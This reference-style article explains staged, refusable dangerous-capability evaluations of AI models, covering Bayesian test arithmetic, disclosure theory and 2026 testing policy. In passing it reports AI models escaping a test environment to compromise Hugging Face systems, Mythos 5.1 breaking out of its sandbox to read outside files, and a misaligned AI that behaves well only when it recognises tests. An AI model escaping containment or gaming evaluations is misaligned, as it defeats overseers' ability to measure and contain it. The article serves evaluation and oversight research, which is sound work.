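# Staged and refusable dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

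## What is a staged, refusable evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen. AI companies, outside testers and governments run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. In a staged, refusable evaluation, the evaluator offers the tests one at a time, and the developer may decline any test before it runs. Later offers can depend on earlier results. The evaluator therefore learns from the developer's choices to accept or decline tests as well as from the results, but the choices are harder to interpret.

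*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to set out the idea in full. It distinguishes what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, and proposes a different kind of test for each. Dangerous-capability evaluations test ability. The paper lists nine abilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere). The paper focuses on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more practical reason for testing. Safeguards are costly and can slow development, so a developer wants to know whether a model has the abilities that make them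 necessary.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle between some actor and some harm, however impressive the capability is. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges, so its explanation may do little for a novice but help a state that already has an enrichment plant a good deal.

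Evaluators rarely let a model attempt the harmful act itself, such as developing a bioweapon. Instead, as *Safety Cases* (2024) explains, they set proxy tasks that call on similar skills. The simplest proxy test returns either an alarm, which points towards danger, or a clear, which points away from it. An alarm is usually more reliable, because a model that completes the task has the ability, whereas a model that fails may only have had a tester who did not know how to get the best out of it. In one example from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software memory flaws in a benchmark. When other testers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

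Shevlane and colleagues expected three groups to run the tests: the developer's staff, outside researchers given access by the developer, and independent auditors. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, count consumers, regulators, funders and the media among those who act on evaluation scores or pass them on. They note that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and depend on published scores, audits and incident reports. They also point to the conflict of interest when a developer pays its own evaluator. In the discussion of the staged design, "the evaluator" means whoever chooses and runs the tests, and "the regulator" means whoever acts on the results. One body may do both jobs.

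### One round of the design

A single round goes as follows.

1. The evaluator offers a test. It tells the developer what the test measures, what access to the model it requires and who will see the result.
2. The developer accepts or refuses. It must do so before the test runs.
3. If the developer accepts, the evaluator runs the test and obtains an alarm or a clear.
4. The disclosure rule takes effect. This rule, which both sides know in advance, settles who hears about the offer, the answer and the result, and when.
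5. The evaluator revises its estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, and then makes another offer or stops.

If the developer refuses at step 2, there is no result, and the evaluator or regulator follows a refusal rule instead. A strict rule requires them to treat the model as dangerous, while a mild one requires them only to record the refusal and move on to the next test. Many options fall in between, such as offering a less intrusive test of the same ability.

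Refusing a test is different from hiding its result, because a developer that refuses avoids the risk of an alarm but also gives up the chance of being cleared. If it could run the test first and publish only good results, it would give up nothing. Whether it can do that depends on the disclosure rule, so a right to refuse means little until someone has specified who sees the results.

Two other ways of organising the same tests make useful comparisons.

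| Design | When the developer can say no | Can later tests depend on earlier results? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, refusable evaluation | Before each test | Yes |
| All-or-nothing battery | Once, before the first test | No, the set is fixed |
| Compulsory battery | Never | No, the set is fixed |

A compulsory battery of tests yields every result on the list, provided that somebody has the authority to impose it. An all-or-nothing battery needs no such authority, but the developer must accept every test or refuse them all, so the evaluator can lose every result because the developer objects to one test. In a staged evaluation, the developer can refuse that test and the evaluator can still run the others. The developer can also see how the evaluation is going before agreeing to more tests, which helps the developer but may hurt the evaluator, depending on how the developer uses the information.

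### Why allow refusal at all?

The plainest reason evaluations are refusable is that many evaluators have no power to require them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with the companies that make them, so it needs their consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the federal standards institute that CAISI is part of, the parties have renegotiated the older agreements to fit the current administration's priorities. The European Union goes further. Dave and colleagues note that its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

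Trade secrets are another reason to let developers refuse individual tests. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that commercial interests and trade-secret protection often prevent regulators from inspecting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training procedure. Regulators can then only test the model's behaviour from outside. A developer might willingly accept such a test but refuse one that requires the weights, which it can't do if it must accept or reject the whole battery.

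The questions and results of some tests can amount to instructions for misuse, so the CSIS primer recommends that developers disclose enough for an audit without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Running a test can also be risky. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. After that, a developer could refuse a cyber test simply because it does not trust the containment. The refusal would still be some evidence of the model's capability, since a developer that fears an escape presumably thinks its model could manage one.

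Testing also takes time, as Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge when they propose a minimum period for it before release. Staff, computing power and a delayed launch all cost a company money, whether its model is harmless or dangerous.

Developers may leave the evaluation when results are bad, and how serious this problem is depends on what they already know. An informed developer knows whether its model is dangerous, perhaps from its own tests, so it can refuse the first test it expects to go badly. An uninformed developer finds out only from the tests it is offered and can only react to results as they come in. Real companies presumably fall somewhere between these two.

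Selective refusal damages the evidence. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyses a family of statistical models where companies decide whether to submit to a regulator's test, and stresses that the regulator sees data only from those that opt in. The regulator's error rate therefore depends on which companies opt in as well as on the test. Economists' standard reply to this worry is called unravelling. If developers with the safest models accept testing, observers will take refusal as a bad sign. The next-safest developers then do better to accept as well, until only the worst are left and refusing gains them nothing. This argument requires observers who notice refusals and tests that cost little to take, and neither is guaranteed for AI.

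### A running example and Bayes' rule

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one AI model in five is dangerous and the rest are harmless. An evaluator has two tests. Test A is a cheap, weak screening test that raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Test B is a deep test that is stronger but costs more. It raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The tests are independent given the model's type, which means that once we know whether a model is dangerous, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the result of the other.

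The evaluator wants the posterior, which is the probability that a model is dangerous once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule gives it, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. One dangerous model to four harmless ones means prior odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. Then

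odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

An alarm on test A has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. A clear result on test A has a ratio of 40/80, or 1/2, because 40% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones come out clear. On test B, an alarm has a ratio of 90/10, or 9, and a clear result has a ratio of 10/90, or 1/9. When both tests run, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for each result. The evaluator then converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so odds of 1/12 become a probability of 1/13.

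| Results | Calculation | Posterior odds | Posterior probability | Models per 1,000 with these results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/9 | 1 to 72 | 1.4% | 584, of which 8 dangerous |
| Only A alarms | 1/4 × 3 × 1/9 | 1 to 12 | 7.7% | 156, of which 12 dangerous |
| Only B alarms | 1/4 × 1/2 × 9 | 9 to 8 | 52.9% | 136, of which 72 dangerous |
| Both alarm | 1/4 × 3 × 9 | 27 to 4 | 87.1% | 124, of which 108 dangerous |

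When the tests disagree, the probability that a model is dangerous depends mostly on test B. A model that triggers the alarm on A but passes B has a 7.7% probability of being dangerous, well below the initial 20%. Using both tests still leaves errors. Of the 200 dangerous models, 8 pass both tests, and 16 of the 800 harmless ones trigger both alarms.

The order of the tests doesn't affect these figures, but it matters a great deal to a developer that can stop halfway. Before any testing, an uninformed developer faces a 26% chance that test B will raise an alarm. If it runs test A first and A comes out clear, the probability of danger falls to 11.1% and the chance of an alarm on B falls to about 19%. If A raises an alarm, those probabilities rise to 42.9% and about 44%. Even a developer that started with no special knowledge of its model then has a good reason to decline test B, which a compulsory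 battery would run anyway.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can produce strong evidence, but it can also mislead. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider an AI coding assistant that starts with even odds of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. They suppose that a misaligned assistant would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently of how it behaved in the others. If the assistant then passes 1,000 tests in a row, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. They present this as the naive version of the argument, because an AI system that recognised the tests could behave well in all of them, and the thousand passes would then be very weak evidence that it is aligned.

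The same problem can arise even if the model isn't trying to deceive the evaluator. If the evaluator uses poor tools for both test A and test B, both may clear a dangerous model for the same reason, so the evaluator should not count the two results as independent evidence of safety. The 1.4% in the table would then be too low.

The four posteriors also assume that both tests would have run regardless of what the developer wanted. If the developer had a choice, its answer is evidence and needs its own likelihood ratio. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) describes a privately informed person who may take a test in front of a market. The market revises its opinion after seeing whether the person takes the test, and again after seeing the result. The first revision requires a theory of who refuses and why, while the second works exactly as in the table.

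### When is one test more informative than another?

Test B is better than test A in a precise sense that the statistician David Blackwell proposed. One test is more informative than another if someone who had only its results could imitate the other test by scrambling them at random, without knowing the truth about the model. Economists call this scrambling "garbling".

With the invented tests, an evaluator can reproduce test A's alarm rates using only test B. If B raises an alarm, the evaluator reports an alarm with probability 65% and a clear otherwise. If B comes out clear, the evaluator reports an alarm with probability 15% and a clear otherwise. The probability of a reported alarm is then 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 60% for a dangerous model and 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 20% for a harmless one, the same as with test A. Since anyone with B's results can produce a substitute for A, a decision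 maker who gets B for the same price can never do worse than with A, whatever is at stake.

Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. A test might raise an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and only 1% of harmless ones. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 50, which no scrambling of test B could produce. But a clear result only about halves the odds that a model is dangerous, while a clear result on B divides them by nine. The test is therefore better than B at confirming danger and worse at ruling it out. Which one an evaluator should prefer depends on whether missing a dangerous model or flagging a harmless one would do more harm.

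Economists usually assume that adding noise to a test's results cannot make the test more expensive. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), which studies an intermediary that sells tests to people who want to prove something about themselves, adopts this assumption and calls it standard. The assumption fits test A and test B reasonably well. However, Blackwell's ordering compares how informative tests are when they are run, and a developer may refuse a refusable test. If developers accept screening tests but refuse deep ones, an evaluator may learn more by offering the less informative screening test.

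### The nearest formal models

Most of the formal results that bear on this design concern sellers, patients, students and job candidates more than AI developers. Kovařík and colleagues describe research on strategic behaviour in AI evaluation as nascent, and the strategic party in their own analysis is the AI model. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) also models the AI system as the strategic party, with private information and permissions that can grow or shrink over time. One of its findings plausibly carries over to this design. Better monitoring gives the overseer more options, but using all the information may not be best, because the way the overseer uses it changes how the other party behaves.

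No published theoretical model seems to have exactly this structure, with one fixed AI model under test, a sequence of tests and a separate right to refuse each one. The closest comes from work on drug approval. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, studied how a regulator facing pharmaceutical companies with drugs of unknown quality could tie rewards to trial evidence so that companies with useless drugs would not apply. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to evidence that arrives in rounds. The company pays an entry fee and may stop or continue after each round.

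Chugg and colleagues ask when such a contract keeps companies with ineffective drugs from expecting a profit, whenever they choose to stop. If the regulator pays out only at the end, the condition is that the reward divided by the entry fee must be an e-process. This is a running score of the evidence whose average, for an ineffective drug, is at most 1 whenever the company stops. Suppose instead that the regulator pays at milestones and charges an entry fee of $1 million. It could promise $5 million if the score reaches 10 and a further $10 million if it reaches 20. For an ineffective drug, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty. Each promise therefore costs the regulator at most $500,000 on average, so the company's expected winnings cannot exceed its fee.

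In AI evaluation, the ineffective drug corresponds to a dangerous model, and the reward to permission to release the model more widely. The result then suggests that an evaluator can let developers quit whenever they like without making it profitable to test a dangerous model and hope for a lucky run. The analogy is imperfect because a company in this contract can end the whole trial but cannot skip one round and take the next. Chugg and colleagues also mention a model by Nguyen and co-authors with the opposite limitation. In that model, the agent repeatedly decides whether to submit, but it submits a new project each time, so evidence about any single project does not build up.

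Other models leave out refusal but are still useful. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an employer chooses from moment to moment how to test a worker on probation. The worker cannot refuse the tests, but a bad worker can imitate a good one with some effort. Sharper tests make imitation more tempting, which limits how hard the employer can usefully test. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) considers an applicant with several qualities to prove and finds that giving the tests in a fixed order is sometimes strictly better than other procedures.

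Singh and colleagues' model is the closest in subject matter because it is about AI providers. A provider knows its own system, the regulator sees only a noisy sample of its behaviour, and the provider decides once whether to pay a fee and enter the market. Perfect screening, in which every compliant provider enters and every non-compliant one stays out, is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is itself non-compliant. A single requirement may well satisfy this condition, but a checklist that a provider fails by missing any one item typically does not. A regulator could therefore be able to screen perfectly with each of two tests alone but not with both together. This concern applies to every kind of test battery, including compulsory ones.

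In nearly all of this work, the regulator controls access to the market. A drug company that abandons its trial cannot sell the drug, while an AI developer that declines a voluntary test can often still release its model. The consequences for the developer then depend on the refusal rule and on how customers, investors and governments react if they learn of the refusal.

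## When are developers offered tests today, and when have they declined?

As of late 2026, developers show unreleased AI models to government testers in the United States and Britain voluntarily, and can refuse. The clearest recent example of a refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the British government's testers. Later that month, newspapers reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other new models as well. It is uncertain how much of the decision to hold back Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own.

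### Who offers the tests

The May 2026 agreements brought the number of developers working with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and staff from other parts of government may take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five as all the major American developers, although Meta is not among them.

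CAISI has little authority of its own. As of May, Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would give it permanent legal standing. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

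A second American scheme, set up by President Trump's Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, covers only hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it is meant to work. National security agencies build a classified benchmark. If a participating developer's model crosses the benchmark's threshold, the government asks the developer to hand the model over for up to 30 days before releasing it to a first group of "trusted partners". This is the closest current American practice comes to a staged evaluation, because the result of one assessment decides whether the government makes a further request.

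Outsiders can't check how the scheme works. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes. On 3 August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies, the White House announced that it had finalised the testing framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The public might never find out if a developer declined to take part.

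In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, does the testing. Its access to models looked secure until September. In May, a minister told the House of Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the leading companies before they deployed their models, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief. In June, the government told the House of Lords that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

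Developers also give private evaluators access to their models. XBOW, a security firm that tests software by attacking it, had ten experts evaluate an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Such firms have no government backing and will often want the developer's business again, so they are presumably less able than AISI or CAISI to insist on anything.

### What the two sides negotiate

A developer that agrees to testing still has to decide what the evaluator gets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often lack access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that a shortage of any of these can make an evaluation less rigorous and its conclusions less certain. A developer may offer plenty of one and little of another, so it helps to describe any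 offer in terms of all three.

| What the evaluator needs | A narrow offer might be | A wide offer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Sending prompts and reading replies, with safeguards on | Safeguards off, and the weights open to inspection |
| Information about it | Public documentation | The developer's own test results and details of training |
| Time | A few days before release | Several weeks, with a repeat on the final version |

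Evaluators call the narrowest kind of access "black-box" and access to the weights "white-box". With "grey-box" access, which lies between them, an evaluator might see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, but not the weights that produce them.

The two sides also have to agree on which version of the model to test, because developers keep changing a model until they release it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before,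 including the earlier Mythos. Anthropic supplied the later version to its partners, so an evaluator with only the earlier one would have underestimated the capabilities those partners were receiving.

Whether the tested model still has its safeguards matters at least as much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. According to CAISI, developers often give it models with these safeguards reduced or removed. If the safeguards are left in place, a tester may measure how well they work and learn little about what the model could do without them.

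The invented test B from the running example shows how much information can be lost when access is restricted. With full access, a clear result on B lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 2.7%. Suppose the developer insists on leaving the safeguards on, and they block most of the evaluator's attempts, so that B raises an alarm for only 30% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and for 5% of harmless ones instead of 10%. A clear result then has a likelihood ratio of 70/95 and lowers the probability of danger only to 15.6%, so the evaluator learns little even though the developer accepted the test and passed it.

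A developer could fairly argue for testing the model with its safeguards on, because that is the version the public will use. This makes sense for finding out what an ordinary customer can do with the product, but not if the worry is that someone will get round the safeguards or steal the weights, or if the developer plans to give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions.

Information and time affect how thoroughly an evaluator can test a model. An evaluator who knows which tools and instructions worked in the developer's own trials doesn't have to rediscover them, and the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo suggests how much this can help. The executive order allows up to 30 days. CAISI's announcement of its new agreements includes neither a minimum period nor a list of tests.

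Some testing terms protect the developer or the state. CAISI's agreements, for example, allow testing in classified environments. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has drafted an "Access–Risk Matrix" of the risks of giving outsiders access to a model and the controls that might reduce them. RUSI (2026) describes the matrix as unfinished and calls for evaluators and cybersecurity specialists to work together more closely. A developer can honestly cite such risks when it offers less access, so it is hard to tell whether a developer that does so is being cautious or evading scrutiny.

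The two sides also need to agree on who may publish the findings. AISI published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026, while CAISI has since stopped publishing altogether.

### The Mythos 5.1 case

Anthropic released two models on 1 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

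The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. British officials told the newspaper they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The government was milder publicly, with a Cabinet Office spokesperson telling ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

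Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. Its announcement, quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported that Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public-sector business, told a conference in September that it wanted the countries in Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, to be able to use all its tools. These statements suggest a delay more than a permanent refusal.

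ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI was in daily conversation with developers, including Anthropic. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September that does not mention Mythos 5.1, Byrne (2026) protested that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request to meet.

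On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

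The official's remark seems to conflict with the fact that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both can be true if American testers had already finished testing Astra, or if the policy was less uniform than the official claimed, but no public information shows which was the case.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* said that the Trump administration had reversed the reported request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

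The main claims are not equally well supported.

| Claim | Who has made it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 at its release | Anthropic, and AISI's director | Both sides agree on the record |
| Comparable US organisations had it before release | The *Financial Times* | Press report, with no public explanation from Anthropic |
| The White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI | Politico's sources, and a British official speaking to Bloomberg | Unnamed officials in both countries agree, but neither company has confirmed it |
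| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of such a request | Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed | Plausible inference |
| The US has withdrawn the request | The *Telegraph* | One newspaper's report |

Anthropic gave at least one outside tester access to Mythos 5.1. In its safety findings on the model, Anthropic reports that an external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic does not name the partner in that passage and rates the incident as low in severity. A company trying to hide a dangerous model would be unlikely to disclose this, but Anthropic could also choose which partners to invite.

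After Anthropic released Fable 5.1, AISI could still test the same underlying model like any other customer, with the public safeguards in place. But it did not have access to the version with looser safeguards, and it had no chance to report problems before release.

Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told The Next Web it was a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a rule that sends models to American testers first gives them first to the institute with less capacity. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web said that withholding one model might be an isolated decision, and suggested watching whether AISI received the next one. The White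 House request, reported about two weeks later, is evidence that the decision was not isolated, though the reported reversal is evidence against McBride's prediction.

### Refusing everything, refusing a part, and being told to refuse

AISI received no version of Mythos 5.1 before release, so the refusal was total for that tester at that stage. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but Mythos 5.1 was already out, and Bloomberg reported that ENISA still had no access to it. Anthropic could say that it was cooperating, and ENISA did learn something, but only about the older model.

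A partial refusal is harder to notice than a total one. Charnock and colleagues complain of limited access and short deadlines in evaluations that went ahead. The evaluator still publishes a result, and readers may not realise that the developer offered, say, three days when the evaluator asked for three weeks. A report that states only the outcome makes the test look stronger than it was.

Sometimes the developer isn't free to accept an offered test. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June the department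 exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. It lifted all the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

While the order stood, AISI could not have tested either model unless Anthropic held a licence, even if Anthropic was willing. The request that Politico reported in September was apparently informal, and a company could in principle have ignored it. But Anthropic had seen in June what the Commerce Department could do, and it was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models, so it had good reason to treat a request as closer to an instruction.

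The unravelling argument treats a refusal as evidence of danger, assuming that the developer decides for itself, based on what it knows about its model. If a government makes the same request about every new model, a refusal is much weaker evidence that any one of them is dangerous. Evaluators who use refusals as evidence therefore have to record who made each decision as well as what it was.

### What developers cannot decline

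The European Union has the strongest power to test a model against its developer's wishes. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when a provider's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can demand access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

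Article 92 lets the Commission compel particular evaluations, but the Act does not set a fixed list of tests for every model or require developers to wait for the Commission's approval before release. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, so some negotiation is likely. ENISA, which spent months negotiating for Mythos 5, is a separate agency and does not have the Article 92 power.

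Developers do most of the testing that the Act requires, either themselves or through evaluators they choose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues object that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. One developer could offer a week of black-box prompting and another a month of access to its weights, and both could call that appropriate. Until the Commission or a court defines the word more precisely, a developer can accept the duty and still refuse much of what an evaluator would want.

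American law requires less of developers. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, but an audit need not involve a new capability test, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures by reading its records and interviewing its staff. Tom's Hardware noted reports in May that the White House was considering compulsory review before release, but the executive order that followed in June was voluntary. In October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Under such a rule, the government learns about failures after they happen, and developers still choose their own tests.

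### How close this comes to a staged design

Developers can already refuse testing, but the other parts of the design are mostly missing. Current agreements seem to cover a whole model rather than individual tests, with the developer providing a version on certain terms and the evaluator running whatever tests it can before the deadline. A developer could presumably object to a single test in private talks, but nobody outside them would hear of it.

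Current testing mostly moves from one model to the next. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, then had access to Mythos and Fable before release, and was then refused access to Mythos 5.1. AISI can learn something about the next model from each result, since a developer usually builds on what it has, but the evidence goes out of date quickly, as Mythos Preview's improvement between versions shows. The executive order's scheme is closer to the design because its second request concerns the same model as its first assessment.

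The public record also doesn't show which tests developers were offered. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has not published how many it proposed. Refusals are rare if it proposed 42, but if it proposed 80, developers turned down about half, and the 40 or so results may come mainly from models that their makers expected to do well. It also isn't public whether AISI asked for Mythos 5.1 by name, which tests it wanted to run, or what answer it received.

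No agency has announced a refusal rule either. When Anthropic left AISI out, no British rule stopped the release, restricted sales or required the company to give a reason. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had written to the AI minister on 4 September, after the escape of OpenAI's agents. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal duties.

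A government could come much closer to a staged design without making tests compulsory. It would need to record each offer before the developer answers, including the model version, access and time requested, and then record the answer and who decided it. AISI and CAISI may already keep such records internally. But unless a regulator can inspect them, the developer's choices provide little evidence, because outsiders can't distinguish a model that nobody offered to test from one whose developer refused every offer.

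## What does a refusal reveal?

A refusal is evidence of danger only if developers with dangerous models refuse more often than developers with harmless ones. The economic theory of disclosure starts from a much stronger claim, that sellers who stay silent fully reveal what they are hiding. This claim holds only under strict conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

### The unravelling argument

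In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller with no competitors could hide a product's quality. In his example, the seller sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may print that number on the box, promise "at least" some number, or print nothing. The seller can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards.

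Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely and that buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as an average one, with 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 do better to label their boxes. Buyers who notice this expect an unlabelled box to hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with 26 to 50 start labelling too. The average drops to about 12, then to 6, and so on until only the empty boxes have no label. Grossman's buyers can reach this conclusion without going through the rounds or knowing the seller's past behaviour, because they can work out that a seller with even three apples would have labelled the box.

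To prove this, suppose that two sellers whose products differ in quality say the same thing. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer a price somewhere in between. But any seller can reveal the exact quality of the product and get the price it deserves. The better seller would get more by doing this and therefore does, so the two no longer say the same thing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and his commission rises with the amount he sells. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman left out is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom meant the game to apply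 also to a regulated firm disclosing data to a regulator.

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make concealment as tempting as possible. AI developers, however, deal with the same government testers for model after model. That gives them an extra reason to be open, since a tester who feels misled about one model can be more suspicious of the next.

### From silence to refusing a test

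Grossman's seller already has the evidence and only decides whether to show it, whereas a developer that accepts a test doesn't yet know the result, and the test may be wrong. Unravelling can still happen, for example with test B, which raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Suppose testing is free, every developer knows whether its own model is dangerous, and developers care only about keeping the evaluator's final estimate of the danger low.

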